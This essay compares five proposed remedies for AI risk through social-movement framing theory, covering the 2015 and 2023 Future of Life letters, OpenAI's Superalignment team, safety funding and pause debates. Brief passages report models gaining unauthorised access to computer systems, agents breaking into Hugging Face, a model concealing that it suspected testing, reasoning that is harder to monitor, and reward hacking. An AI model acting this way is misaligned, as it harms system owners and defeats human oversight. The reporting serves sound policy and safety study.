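# Five remedies for AI risk: alignment research, licensing, compute thresholds, evaluations and a pause

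## What is a prognostic frame, and which remedies have been proposed for AI risk?

Some researchers, campaigners and company executives believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. They agree much less about how to prevent it. Since 2015 they have proposed five main remedies: funding technical research to make AI systems safe, licensing the companies that build them, basing companies' legal duties on how much computing power they use, testing systems for dangerous abilities, and stopping or slowing development.

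The argument is mainly about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Companies train these models by running vast amounts of text and other data through them and adjusting their internal numbers until their output improves. The warnings are mainly about two kinds of harm. In misuse, a person uses the model for a destructive purpose, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. In a loss of control, the model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

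Sociologists who study social movements use the term "prognostic frame" for the remedy a movement proposes for a problem, including who should carry it out. The term is a little misleading because a prognostic frame is closer to a doctor's prescription than to a prognosis, which is a forecast.

### Framing and resonance

Erving Goffman brought the word "frame" into sociology in 1974 to describe the mental schemes people use to make sense of what happens around them. David Snow and Robert Benford applied it to protest. Their 1988 article, *Ideology, Frame Resonance, and Participant Mobilization*, divided the persuading that a movement has to do into three tasks. Activists must say what is wrong and who or what is to blame (diagnostic framing), say what to do about it (prognostic framing), and give people a reason to take part (motivational framing). Snow and Benford built on the work of John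 Wilson, who had divided ideology in much the same way in 1973.

Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, reviewed the research that followed. Some of it suggests that how people diagnose a problem limits which remedies look reasonable to them, though Benford and Snow treat this as a tendency that still needs testing. They also describe how activists against nuclear weapons who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it, and stayed motivated by talking about duty instead. People who warn of extinction by AI run the same risk, which is one reason they need a remedy that sounds achievable.

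A specific remedy also helps. The textbook chapter *The Role of Ideas* illustrates this with a study by Daniel Cress and Snow of fifteen organisations working for homeless people in American cities. A group that names "homelessness" as the problem and "the government" as the culprit has a vague frame, while a group that complains of conditions in the shelters and calls on the people who run them to make repairs has a clear one. Cress and Snow found clear diagnostic or prognostic frames more consistently than any other condition among the groups that got what they wanted. Fifteen organisations is a small sample, and Benford and Snow say that one study hardly settles the matter.

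Resonance is the degree to which a frame convinces its audience. Benford and Snow trace it to credibility and salience. A frame is credible if the activists' claims and conduct are consistent, if the claims seem to fit events, and if the speaker has standing. To gain standing, peace groups in the 1980s had former members of the defence establishment speak at their events, among them Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg. The claims only have to seem to the audience to fit events, so even false claims can be credible. Benford and Snow's example is the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members killed themselves because they believed a spacecraft behind a comet would carry them to heaven. Salience depends on whether the frame touches beliefs central to the audience's lives, matches their everyday experience, and fits stories already familiar in their culture.

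Remedies for AI risk might fall short on some points in this list. The head of an AI company has as much standing on the subject as anybody, but can be accused of inconsistency each time the company trains a more powerful model. People also encounter AI in ordinary life now, but not machines that escape human control.

Resonance, though, can't explain why one frame beats another unless an observer can measure it before knowing the outcome. Benford and Snow concede that studies of such contests mostly end in the tautology that the winners had the more resonant frame. They also cite Steve Valocchi's finding that the "rights" frame prevailed inside the American civil rights movement because of who controlled the funding, whom political elites listened to and whom they repressed, rather than because of its cultural appeal.

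*What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research*, by Oliver and Johnston, raised a different objection in 2000, that framing theory makes political ideas look like marketing. People also hold ideologies, which are connected beliefs about how society works and what is right, and they form them through reasoning and education as much as by responding to slogans. In the American conflict over abortion, both sides used the language of rights, one for the fetus and the other for the woman, so people with opposed ideologies shared a single frame. Similarly, one person may ask for AI licences because they fear extinction and another because they want fewer competitors, and nobody can tell their motives from the proposal alone.

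### The nuclear freeze and arms control

The American campaign against nuclear weapons shows that people who share a fear can disagree about the remedy. By 1980 official arms control meant negotiated treaties such as SALT I and SALT II, which limited certain American and Soviet weapons, and test-ban talks held on and off since the late 1950s. Randall Forsberg, a doctoral student in military policy, wanted a goal that ordinary voters could understand, so she proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people", she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

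Forsberg's institute and three peace groups published the proposal in April 1980 as the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg and a fellow activist drew up a four-year plan to win over the peace organisations, then the big interest groups, then "Middle America", before entering electoral politics. Within a few years, as the National Academies noted, the freeze had moved to the front of the public debate on arms control.

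Both camps thought that an unchecked arms race might end in nuclear war. They disagreed about how much to ask for and whom to trust with the job. Arms controllers relied on specialists who bargained over one treaty at a time. Some pacifist groups had opposed SALT II because it would have let each side add about 4,000 warheads, and they considered such a high ceiling part of the arms race. In November 1982 the Federation of American Scientists published testimony on the freeze from Forsberg and from Paul Warnke, a former chief SALT negotiator. Jeremy Stone, who opened the session, said the public's interest obliged the experts to pay attention.

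The campaign also learned that organisers may have to narrow a remedy to win a vote. *The Role of Ideas*, drawing on Snow and Benford's 1988 article, describes a California ballot measure that first called for a freeze and for diverting weapons money to "meet human needs". When polls predicted defeat, the organisers cut the clause about money, and the measure passed.

Benford and Snow also describe bitter quarrels among opponents of nuclear weapons over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or the superpowers, so some of their disagreement over remedies may have come from disagreement over causes. The American movement against the death penalty is a clearer example of disagreement over remedies. One wing campaigns to abolish capital punishment, and the other goes to court to save its clients one by one. Both want the executions to stop, and each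 recognises that it needs the other.

### Three manifestos about AI

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, carried out a similar exercise on AI. They used a related concept, the "sociotechnical imaginary", which Sheila Jasanoff defined as a shared and publicly performed vision of a desirable future that science and technology can bring about. They read one manifesto-like text from each of three camps. They chose *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for the people who fear extinction. They chose *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, for the "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They chose the research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published in 2022 for the critics of AI's present harms. They asked what future each text describes, who gains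 and loses in it, what part science plays, and whether people can still change course.

Each text pairs a diagnosis with a way of governing AI, or with leaving it ungoverned. MIRI expects a superintelligent system with the wrong goals to disempower or kill everybody, and calls for an international "off switch" that would let governments halt or strictly control development. Andreessen regards stagnation as the danger and regulators as a cause of it, so he would leave entrepreneurs and markets alone. DAIR locates the harm in existing inequality. It wants the communities affected by a technology to help design it, be paid for that work, and be free to refuse the technology altogether.

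Oldenburg and Papyshev object to all three because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt one particular cure. They want governments to record the harms that AI actually causes, compensate the victims, try out rules on a small scale and revise them. They consider the objection that a catastrophe may be invisible until it is too late to learn from it. They answer that most AI failures so far have been observable and repeatable, and that nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents and near misses, though they admit that the comparison may not hold. This answer will not persuade anyone who fears an irreversible loss of control, because that person doubts there will be a second chance.

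The study rests on only three texts, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call the result a snapshot. They also find traces of the same thinking in government policy, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but say they do not know whether such ideas reach officials through lobbying, the press or some other route. A resemblance between a manifesto and a law is weak evidence that one led to the other. MIRI also does not represent everyone who fears a catastrophe, since it wants development to stop while others with much the same fear would settle for tests or licences. Most of the argument over the five remedies is among people who share this fear, and a single text cannot show the range of their views.

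### The five remedies compared

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Under pacing, a milder alternative to a pause (or moratorium), developers or governments deliberately slow the growth of AI's abilities without halting it.

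| Remedy | What to do | Who must act | What its supporters assume about the problem | What it costs AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Fund technical work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend | Researchers, with money from donors, companies and governments | The danger is an unsolved technical problem, and there is time to solve it | Little: salaries and computing time, some of which also improves the product |
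| Licensing | Forbid the training or release of certain models without a regulator's prior approval | A legislature, then a regulator with expert staff | Developers will not restrain themselves, and a regulator can tell a safe model from a dangerous one | Delay, legal work and the risk of a refusal, all harder on small firms |
| Compute threshold | Apply legal duties to models whose training compute exceeds a set amount | Governments draw the line; developers count and report | Danger grows with the scale of training | Almost nothing below the line; above it, whatever the attached duties cost |
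| Evaluations | Test what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold | Developers, outside testers and government institutes | Dangerous abilities show up in tests before they do harm | Staff time and access for testers, and a delayed release if failure has consequences |
| Pause | Halt training or release above some level of ability, for a set time or until certain conditions hold | All the leading developers at once, which in practice means several governments | Neither research nor regulation will catch up while development continues | Lost revenue, idle equipment and lost ground to anyone who carries on |

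Most of the disagreement is over the column of assumptions. Oldenburg and Papyshev, for example, criticize the 2023 executive order's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP for equating the amount of computation with danger. They argue that the harm a system does also depends on how people use it after its release and how it behaves in unforeseen conditions. A defender of thresholds can accept this and still want one, arguing that a regulator has to start looking somewhere and can count operations before a model exists.

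Several of the remedies do not work alone. A compute threshold identifies some models but does not specify what should happen to them, so a legislator has to attach a duty to it. A regulator who grants licences needs grounds for refusing one, and evaluations are the most likely source. An evaluation yields only information unless a rule specifies what follows from a bad result. Nobody can enforce a pause without a way to detect training, and computing power is the natural thing to monitor because large training runs use many specialised chips in buildings that draw a lot of electricity. If a pause is to last until AI is safe, somebody also has to do the alignment research that would make it safe and run the tests that would confirm it.

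A single law could combine all five remedies. Developers would report every training run above a certain size and submit the resulting model to tests. They would receive a licence if the model passed. If it failed, they would pause while publicly funded researchers worked out why.

Such a law would not end the disagreement. People who believe a capable model can hide its abilities from testers will see a testing regime as permission to keep developing AI, while those who believe rival states will never agree to stop will see a campaign for a pause as a waste of political goodwill. Money and attention are also limited, and a government that has just set up a testing institute may feel it has done its part.

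### The ladder of uptake

Some of these proposals have become law somewhere and others have gone no further than open letters. Uptake here means how far a remedy has got, on a ladder with five rungs:

1. Public discussion. People argue for the remedy in print, at hearings or in the street, and nobody has promised anything.
2. Voluntary commitment. A company or government promises to carry the remedy out, but no court can hold it to the promise.
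3. Executive action. A president, minister or agency acts on it under existing powers.
4. Statute. A legislature writes it into law.
5. Enforced duty. An authority applies the law to an actual company, by inspecting it, fining it or refusing it permission.

A remedy can skip stages on its way to adoption, and it can also be reversed. The 2023 order that set a compute threshold was an executive action, and under the next president the White House issued an order with a nearly opposite purpose, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". A statute is harder to undo, but a company may treat it much like a voluntary promise until somebody enforces it.

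Public discussion and binding rules need separate scores because a remedy can have much of one and little of the other. The nuclear freeze received wide newspaper coverage and won a statewide vote in California, but no state's voters could oblige the federal government, let alone the Soviet Union, to stop building warheads. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training became famous within days, but no government acted on it. A numerical threshold in an executive order, however, can bind the largest AI companies while most voters have never heard of it.

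A remedy that reaches a higher rung is often a reduced version of the original proposal, as the Californian organisers' missing clause illustrates. A legislature may begin with a licensing bill and end with a transparency law, which requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report incidents but lets them train and release models without approval. A statute then exists, but licensing itself has got no further than discussion.

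## Why was paying for alignment research the first remedy, and what are its limits?

Alignment research was the first of the five remedies to attract organised support and serious money, and for several years it had little competition. Its supporters argue, roughly, that an AI system is dangerous when its developers cannot make it do what they intend, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system cleverer than its developers will do so. They see this as a technical problem that researchers may solve with enough time and money. They expect developers to adopt the solution voluntarily, because no company wants to sell a machine that disobeys its owners and because the fix will cost little compared with their other spending.

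Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the money, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safer. If the tax is close to zero, developers will adopt good safety research without any law. If it is high, a developer who accepts it falls behind one who doesn't, so somebody has to make both accept it. A research grant can lower the tax, but it can't compel developers to accept what remains.

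### The 2015 letter and the first grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity that works on catastrophic risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The institute's accompanying open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was mild. Its signatories wrote that AI was advancing steadily and that researchers should study "how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". They did not mention extinction or ask any government to impose restrictions.

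People who agreed on little else could therefore sign the letter. In *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge listed some of the first 70 or so signatories, including the three founders of Google DeepMind, the president of the main scientific association for AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI may kill everybody. By the time *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* later that year, nearly 7,000 people had signed.

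A longer research agenda accompanied the letter and divided the computer science work into four kinds. Verification means checking whether engineers built a system to its specification, and validity means checking whether that specification was the right one. Security means keeping attackers out. Control, the kind closest to the fear of losing control of AI, means ensuring that people can still correct a system after it has gone wrong.

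On 15 January Elon Musk, one of the signatories, gave the institute $10 million. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", Musk said, according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). CSER reported that most of the money was for technical research and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy.

Almost 300 teams applied, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). The institute chose 37 of them on 1 July, as Kumar (2015) announced in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, and planned to give them about $7 million. It had planned to spend about $6 million in this round, but the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000. One team wanted AI to learn people's preferences from their body language,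 and another wanted to build a system that could explain its decisions. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a new policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge.

The grants averaged about $190,000 per team over three years, which might pay for a doctoral student but not for a laboratory. The funders were mainly trying to start a field. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped to create Open Philanthropy, described the call for proposals in its note *Future of Life Institute grant* as an important step for a "nascent field".

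### Concrete problems

Most machine-learning researchers still had little idea what an experiment on AI safety would look like. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave them some in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagined an office cleaning robot and asked how it might cause an accident that nobody intended:

1. It knocks over a vase because the shortest route to the dirt runs through it (negative side effects).
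2. It earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up or shuts off its cameras (reward hacking).
3. It cannot ask its owner about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from occasional answers (scalable oversight).
4. It experiments with mopping techniques and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
5. It learned its job in an office and now works on a factory floor, where the same habits are dangerous (distributional shift).

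A student could study any of these with the small systems of 2016 and find them interesting without believing in superintelligence. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, now a leading AI company, so some of the people who defined the research problem went on to build the systems it concerns.

### Why hardly anyone objected

Paying for alignment research forbids nothing, and it gives scientists grants and a new subject to publish on. Companies can hire the people it trains and use or ignore the results. A minister can fund it with a line in a budget, whereas licensing requires a new law, a regulator and a fight with the industry. The 2015 letter also had the credibility that Benford and Snow describe, because leading AI scientists were asking for research in their own field.

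Some AI scientists dismissed the fear behind this research. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But Ng was questioning how urgent the danger was, and someone who thinks a danger is remote has little reason to campaign against a few million dollars of grants to study it. Critics of AI's present harms had a better reason to object, because the money and attention spent on future systems might otherwise have gone to people whom existing systems were hurting.

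### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the largest promise of this kind up to then. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to a "Superalignment" team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the central technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to stop such a system from "going rogue".

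OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had obtained by mid-2023, but it was continually buying more. If its total tripled, the team's share would fall below 7% even if OpenAI kept the promise in full.

Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check it thoroughly, and then use many copies of it to work on aligning its successors. In December 2023 the team published an experiment on the hardest part of the plan, getting a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. A small model at GPT-2's level labelled examples, making some mistakes, and the team trained the far more capable GPT-4 on those labels. With an adjustment that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answer when it differed from the label, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers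 people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires in practice.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into its planned four years. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI had never allocated the promised 20%. Leike's public account is consistent with theirs. On the ladder of uptake, OpenAI's promise was a voluntary commitment, and no outsider had the right to check whether the company was keeping it.

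### Who pays now

Governments began funding alignment research later than donors. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy jointly opened a programme of about $20 million for research on safe learning systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from the British government, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and other backers. The project offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects.

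The private sums are larger. Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety proposals in February 2025 had a budget of about $40 million for five months. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, has given $36 million to a single non-profit, Redwood Research. That is about five times the whole 2015 round. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited founders to start new safety projects under the name *Project Tailwind*, saying there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

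Companies often give computing power instead of cash. On 15 October 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that it would provide $250 million worth of computing power to safety research in Britain, at $50 million a year for five years (Carrillo, 2026, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*). This helps because experiments on large models are expensive, but Nvidia is giving away its own product, so the gift probably costs it less than $250 million. On a much smaller scale, Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for its own training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

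Much of this money rises and falls with the industry it is meant to make safer. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast covers every cause, not only AI safety, and Stan points out that it assumed Anthropic and OpenAI would list successfully on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed. This dependence is awkward for Redwood. OpenAI called it in as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and a boom in AI shares may pay for the next such investigation.

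In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, the grantmaker Austin Chen (2026) asked colleagues how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One relayed an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the big individual donors are also heavily invested in AI. Another colleague was less worried, because safety funding might matter less if AI stalled. This holds if a crash slows AI down, but share prices can also collapse while AI research continues.

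### Research without obligation

A developer may ignore safety researchers' findings. The usual reply is that developers adopt useful results anyway, as they did with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to train AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better, and presented it as a way to give machines goals that nobody could write down as a formula. OpenAI then applied it to language models, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with the method to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year the method helped to make ChatGPT a success. No regulator had to require it, because it had a negative alignment tax, meaning that it made the models more useful.

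The same case is also the best evidence for another complaint, that safety research speeds up the race it is supposed to make safe. A more obedient model is a better product, and the customers and investment it attracts help pay for a more powerful one. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, answered in 2023 that companies would soon have found something similar, and that alignment researchers needed to get past the simple problems to reach the hard ones. His first point is plausible for human feedback, because the commercial reward was so obvious. But it also implies that companies are most likely to adopt research they would have done anyway for their own reasons. Donors add more when they pay for work with no commercial use, but companies have the least reason to adopt that work.

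Campaigners for stronger measures also worry that a research programme lets companies and governments look busy. In 2023, soon after OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira argued in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that the company should stop rather than rely on the new team. Events in Britain give this worry some support. In 2024 the Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill when it opened the Alignment Project a year later. That doesn't prove the grants replaced the law, since ministers also had American opposition to consider. Research can also help a regulator, because the tests a licensing system would probably rely on began as a branch of safety research.

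### Is the research keeping up?

The most serious doubt is whether alignment research can be done in time. If AI's abilities grow faster than the means of controlling them, more money may not be enough, and some alignment researchers now support slowing AI down for that reason. The hope behind Superalignment was that AI would do much of the research, which would then speed up as AI improved. But people would have to rely on the work of AI systems before knowing whether those systems could be trusted.

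Incidents in 2026 show how far alignment research has progressed with models already in use. In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing. The models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards, and in the three incidents Anthropic reported, a misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames operational security but also two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second resembles the example of the robot and the vase. Anthropic had described both problems in documents published with earlier models, so researchers had found them well before they could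 fix them, and the company kept releasing models in the meantime.

Much of the research now aims to detect such behaviour. The easiest method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but advances in capability are making this less dependable. Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

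Interpretability researchers look inside the model instead. Its working state consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model to turn an activation into a passage of English and another to rebuild the original numbers from that passage alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close, the passage must have carried much of the information. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. This matters because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

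This is among the best examples of a developer taking up safety research without being forced to, though the researchers were its own staff. The work also has a clear weakness, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had to confirm their findings by other means.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to seek a complete account of how a neural network works. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it and run them on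 deployed models. Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

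## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, and why did governments not act on it?

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on developers to stop training anything more powerful until they and outside experts had worked out how to make it safe. If developers refused, the institute wanted governments to force them to stop. This went much further than its mild 2015 letter on research priorities. No leading developer agreed to stop, and no government tried to make one do so. Campaigners who later took up the idea asked for more, and by the end of 2025 their best-known demand was a ban with no end date.

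### The letter, clause by clause

The demand itself takes up only a few lines of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023).

The pause was to last at least six months. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would oversee. The rules were meant to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction. Nobody in 2023 knew how to meet that standard for a large language model. A footnote claims ample legal precedent, but its example, the OECD's principles on AI, only rules out an "unreasonable safety risk". The letter does not explain what should happen if the rules are not ready after six months.

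The pause covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which exempted every product already on sale and nearly all AI research. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the phrase was unclear. The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4. An outside estimate cited by the institute was about eight times the amount used for the next largest model. A competitor could therefore have trained a model with several times the computation of its previous best without breaking the pause.

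The pause also had to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", since no company would want to stop alone. The letter does not name these actors or describe how anyone would check that they had paused.

The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. It did not specify which governments should act, under what law or for how long.

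To support its call for a pause, the institute quoted OpenAI, which had written a month earlier that the most advanced developers might "at some point" have to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The institute replied, "That point is now." It also argued that scientists had paused before. In the 1970s biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, then resumed under rules agreed at the Asilomar conference of 1975. But most of those biologists worked in universities on public grants and had no investors waiting for a product.

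### The milder remedies in the package

The letter also asks for audits, new regulators, liability rules and public money for safety research. Three weeks later the institute set these requests out at length in the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which makes seven recommendations to governments:

1. Require independent auditors to certify powerful general-purpose models before release.
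2. Let companies use large amounts of specialised computing power only after a risk assessment, and make cloud providers check who their customers are.
3. Set up national AI agencies that can investigate developers and act on what they find.
4. Make developers of general-purpose models strictly liable for harm, so that a victim need not prove negligence.
5. Require hidden watermarks in models, so that a developer can trace a leaked copy, as Meta could not when its LLaMA model leaked that March.
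6. Spend more on technical safety research, including at least a quarter of the resources of any national AI laboratory.
7. Develop standards for identifying AI-generated content, and make chatbots disclose that they are not people.

Together the two documents contained some version of all five remedies. The institute wanted governments to adopt the seven measures whether or not the companies paused, and admitted that six months might be too short to carry them out. This was sensible planning, but it also meant that a minister could give the letter a respectable response without imposing a pause.

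### Who signed, and what they believed

Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 signatories on the first day, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell advised on the text. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* also mentions Rachel Bronson, president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock. Within days the institute reported that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, and its page now shows 31,810 signatures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

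The letter got onto social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters added names. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the false signatories included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The same article reports that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, with about €3.5 million. Musk had also incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the month the letter was published, which made it easy to suspect that he supported a pause to gain time for his own company.

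Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked some of the less famous signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory admitted to not having read all of the letter.

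People signed the letter because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to reach regulators or the public. Their own worries were mostly about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. A minority wanted stronger measures than the letter proposed. James Koppel, who feared human extinction, thought nobody could safely build anything beyond GPT-4.

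The paper is coursework that was not peer-reviewed, and people who answer such an email may differ from those who ignore it. Still, it suggests that so many experts signed the letter partly because they could do so without believing in its remedy. Any government official who called a few of them would have learned that they did not expect a pause.

### Objections to a pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argues for slowing down now, but writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anybody to much effect, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

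That may be true of some experiments, but the institute mainly wanted time for writing rules and setting up regulators, which does not require a deceptive model. OpenAI's Superalignment team also got informative results from GPT-4 later that year. Anthropic had a lot to lose from a pause, because it had launched its first commercial chatbot the same month as the letter.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, a September 2023 essay, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would do harm. Belrose predicted that alignment research would stall without new models to test ideas on, and that plausible but false theories would become orthodoxy. Belrose also warned of sudden jumps in ability. Chips and training methods would keep improving during a pause, so developers could train a far more powerful model as soon as it ended, and researchers would have had no chance to learn from the models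 in between.

A longer pause would make the jump worse. If a given budget buys twice as much effective training every six months, developers could double their effective training at once after a six-month pause. After five years, they could increase it about a thousandfold, the equivalent of ten doublings. A regulator could spread the jump out by raising the limit in steps, if it could resist the companies' demands to go faster.

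Other opponents worried about foreign competition. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that a pause would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). He wanted technology companies to set standards together instead (Bloomberg Law, 2023, *Former Google CEO Rejects AI Research Pause Over China Fears*). The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control.

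The institute defended the pause against Schmidt by saying it was short. But a short pause leaves little time for anything useful, and a longer one gives rivals more time to catch up and makes the jump in AI capabilities larger when it ends. A worldwide pause would stop rivals from catching up if each country could check that the others were complying. The institute proposed that governments monitor data centres and that chips alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. No government had such a system in 2023, and the hardware for it was largely a research idea.

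Researchers who study the present harms of AI objected to the letter's account of the dangers rather than to the pause itself. The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that paper, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) that the Future of Life Institute was spreading fear and "AI hype" about imaginary digital minds. They said it ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products produce. In AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Sarah Myers West also complained that the letter distracted from regulation and enforcement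 that people needed immediately.

In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called the pause letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats a company's sales pitch. They also doubted that anyone could contain language models the way governments contain nuclear weapons, because knowledge of how to build them was widespread, costs were falling, and a model they put in the same class as GPT-3 already ran on a laptop. They recommended product-safety law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical assistant.

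The institute replied that present harms also mattered and that it had supported laws against them. Its critics were right that a pause on new models would not help workers or artists whom existing models had harmed. But their confidence that loss of control was a fantasy now looks misplaced, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Kapoor and Narayanan had warned that AI assistants would become a security problem, though they were thinking of outsiders hijacking them.

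### What governments did instead

The British government published a white paper on AI on 29 March 2023, just as the letter was making headlines, and promised a "pro-innovation" approach with no new regulator. Two days later the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. This was the nearest thing to a government-imposed pause that spring, but the authority acted on privacy grounds and against an existing product. It could act quickly because it already had the legal power.

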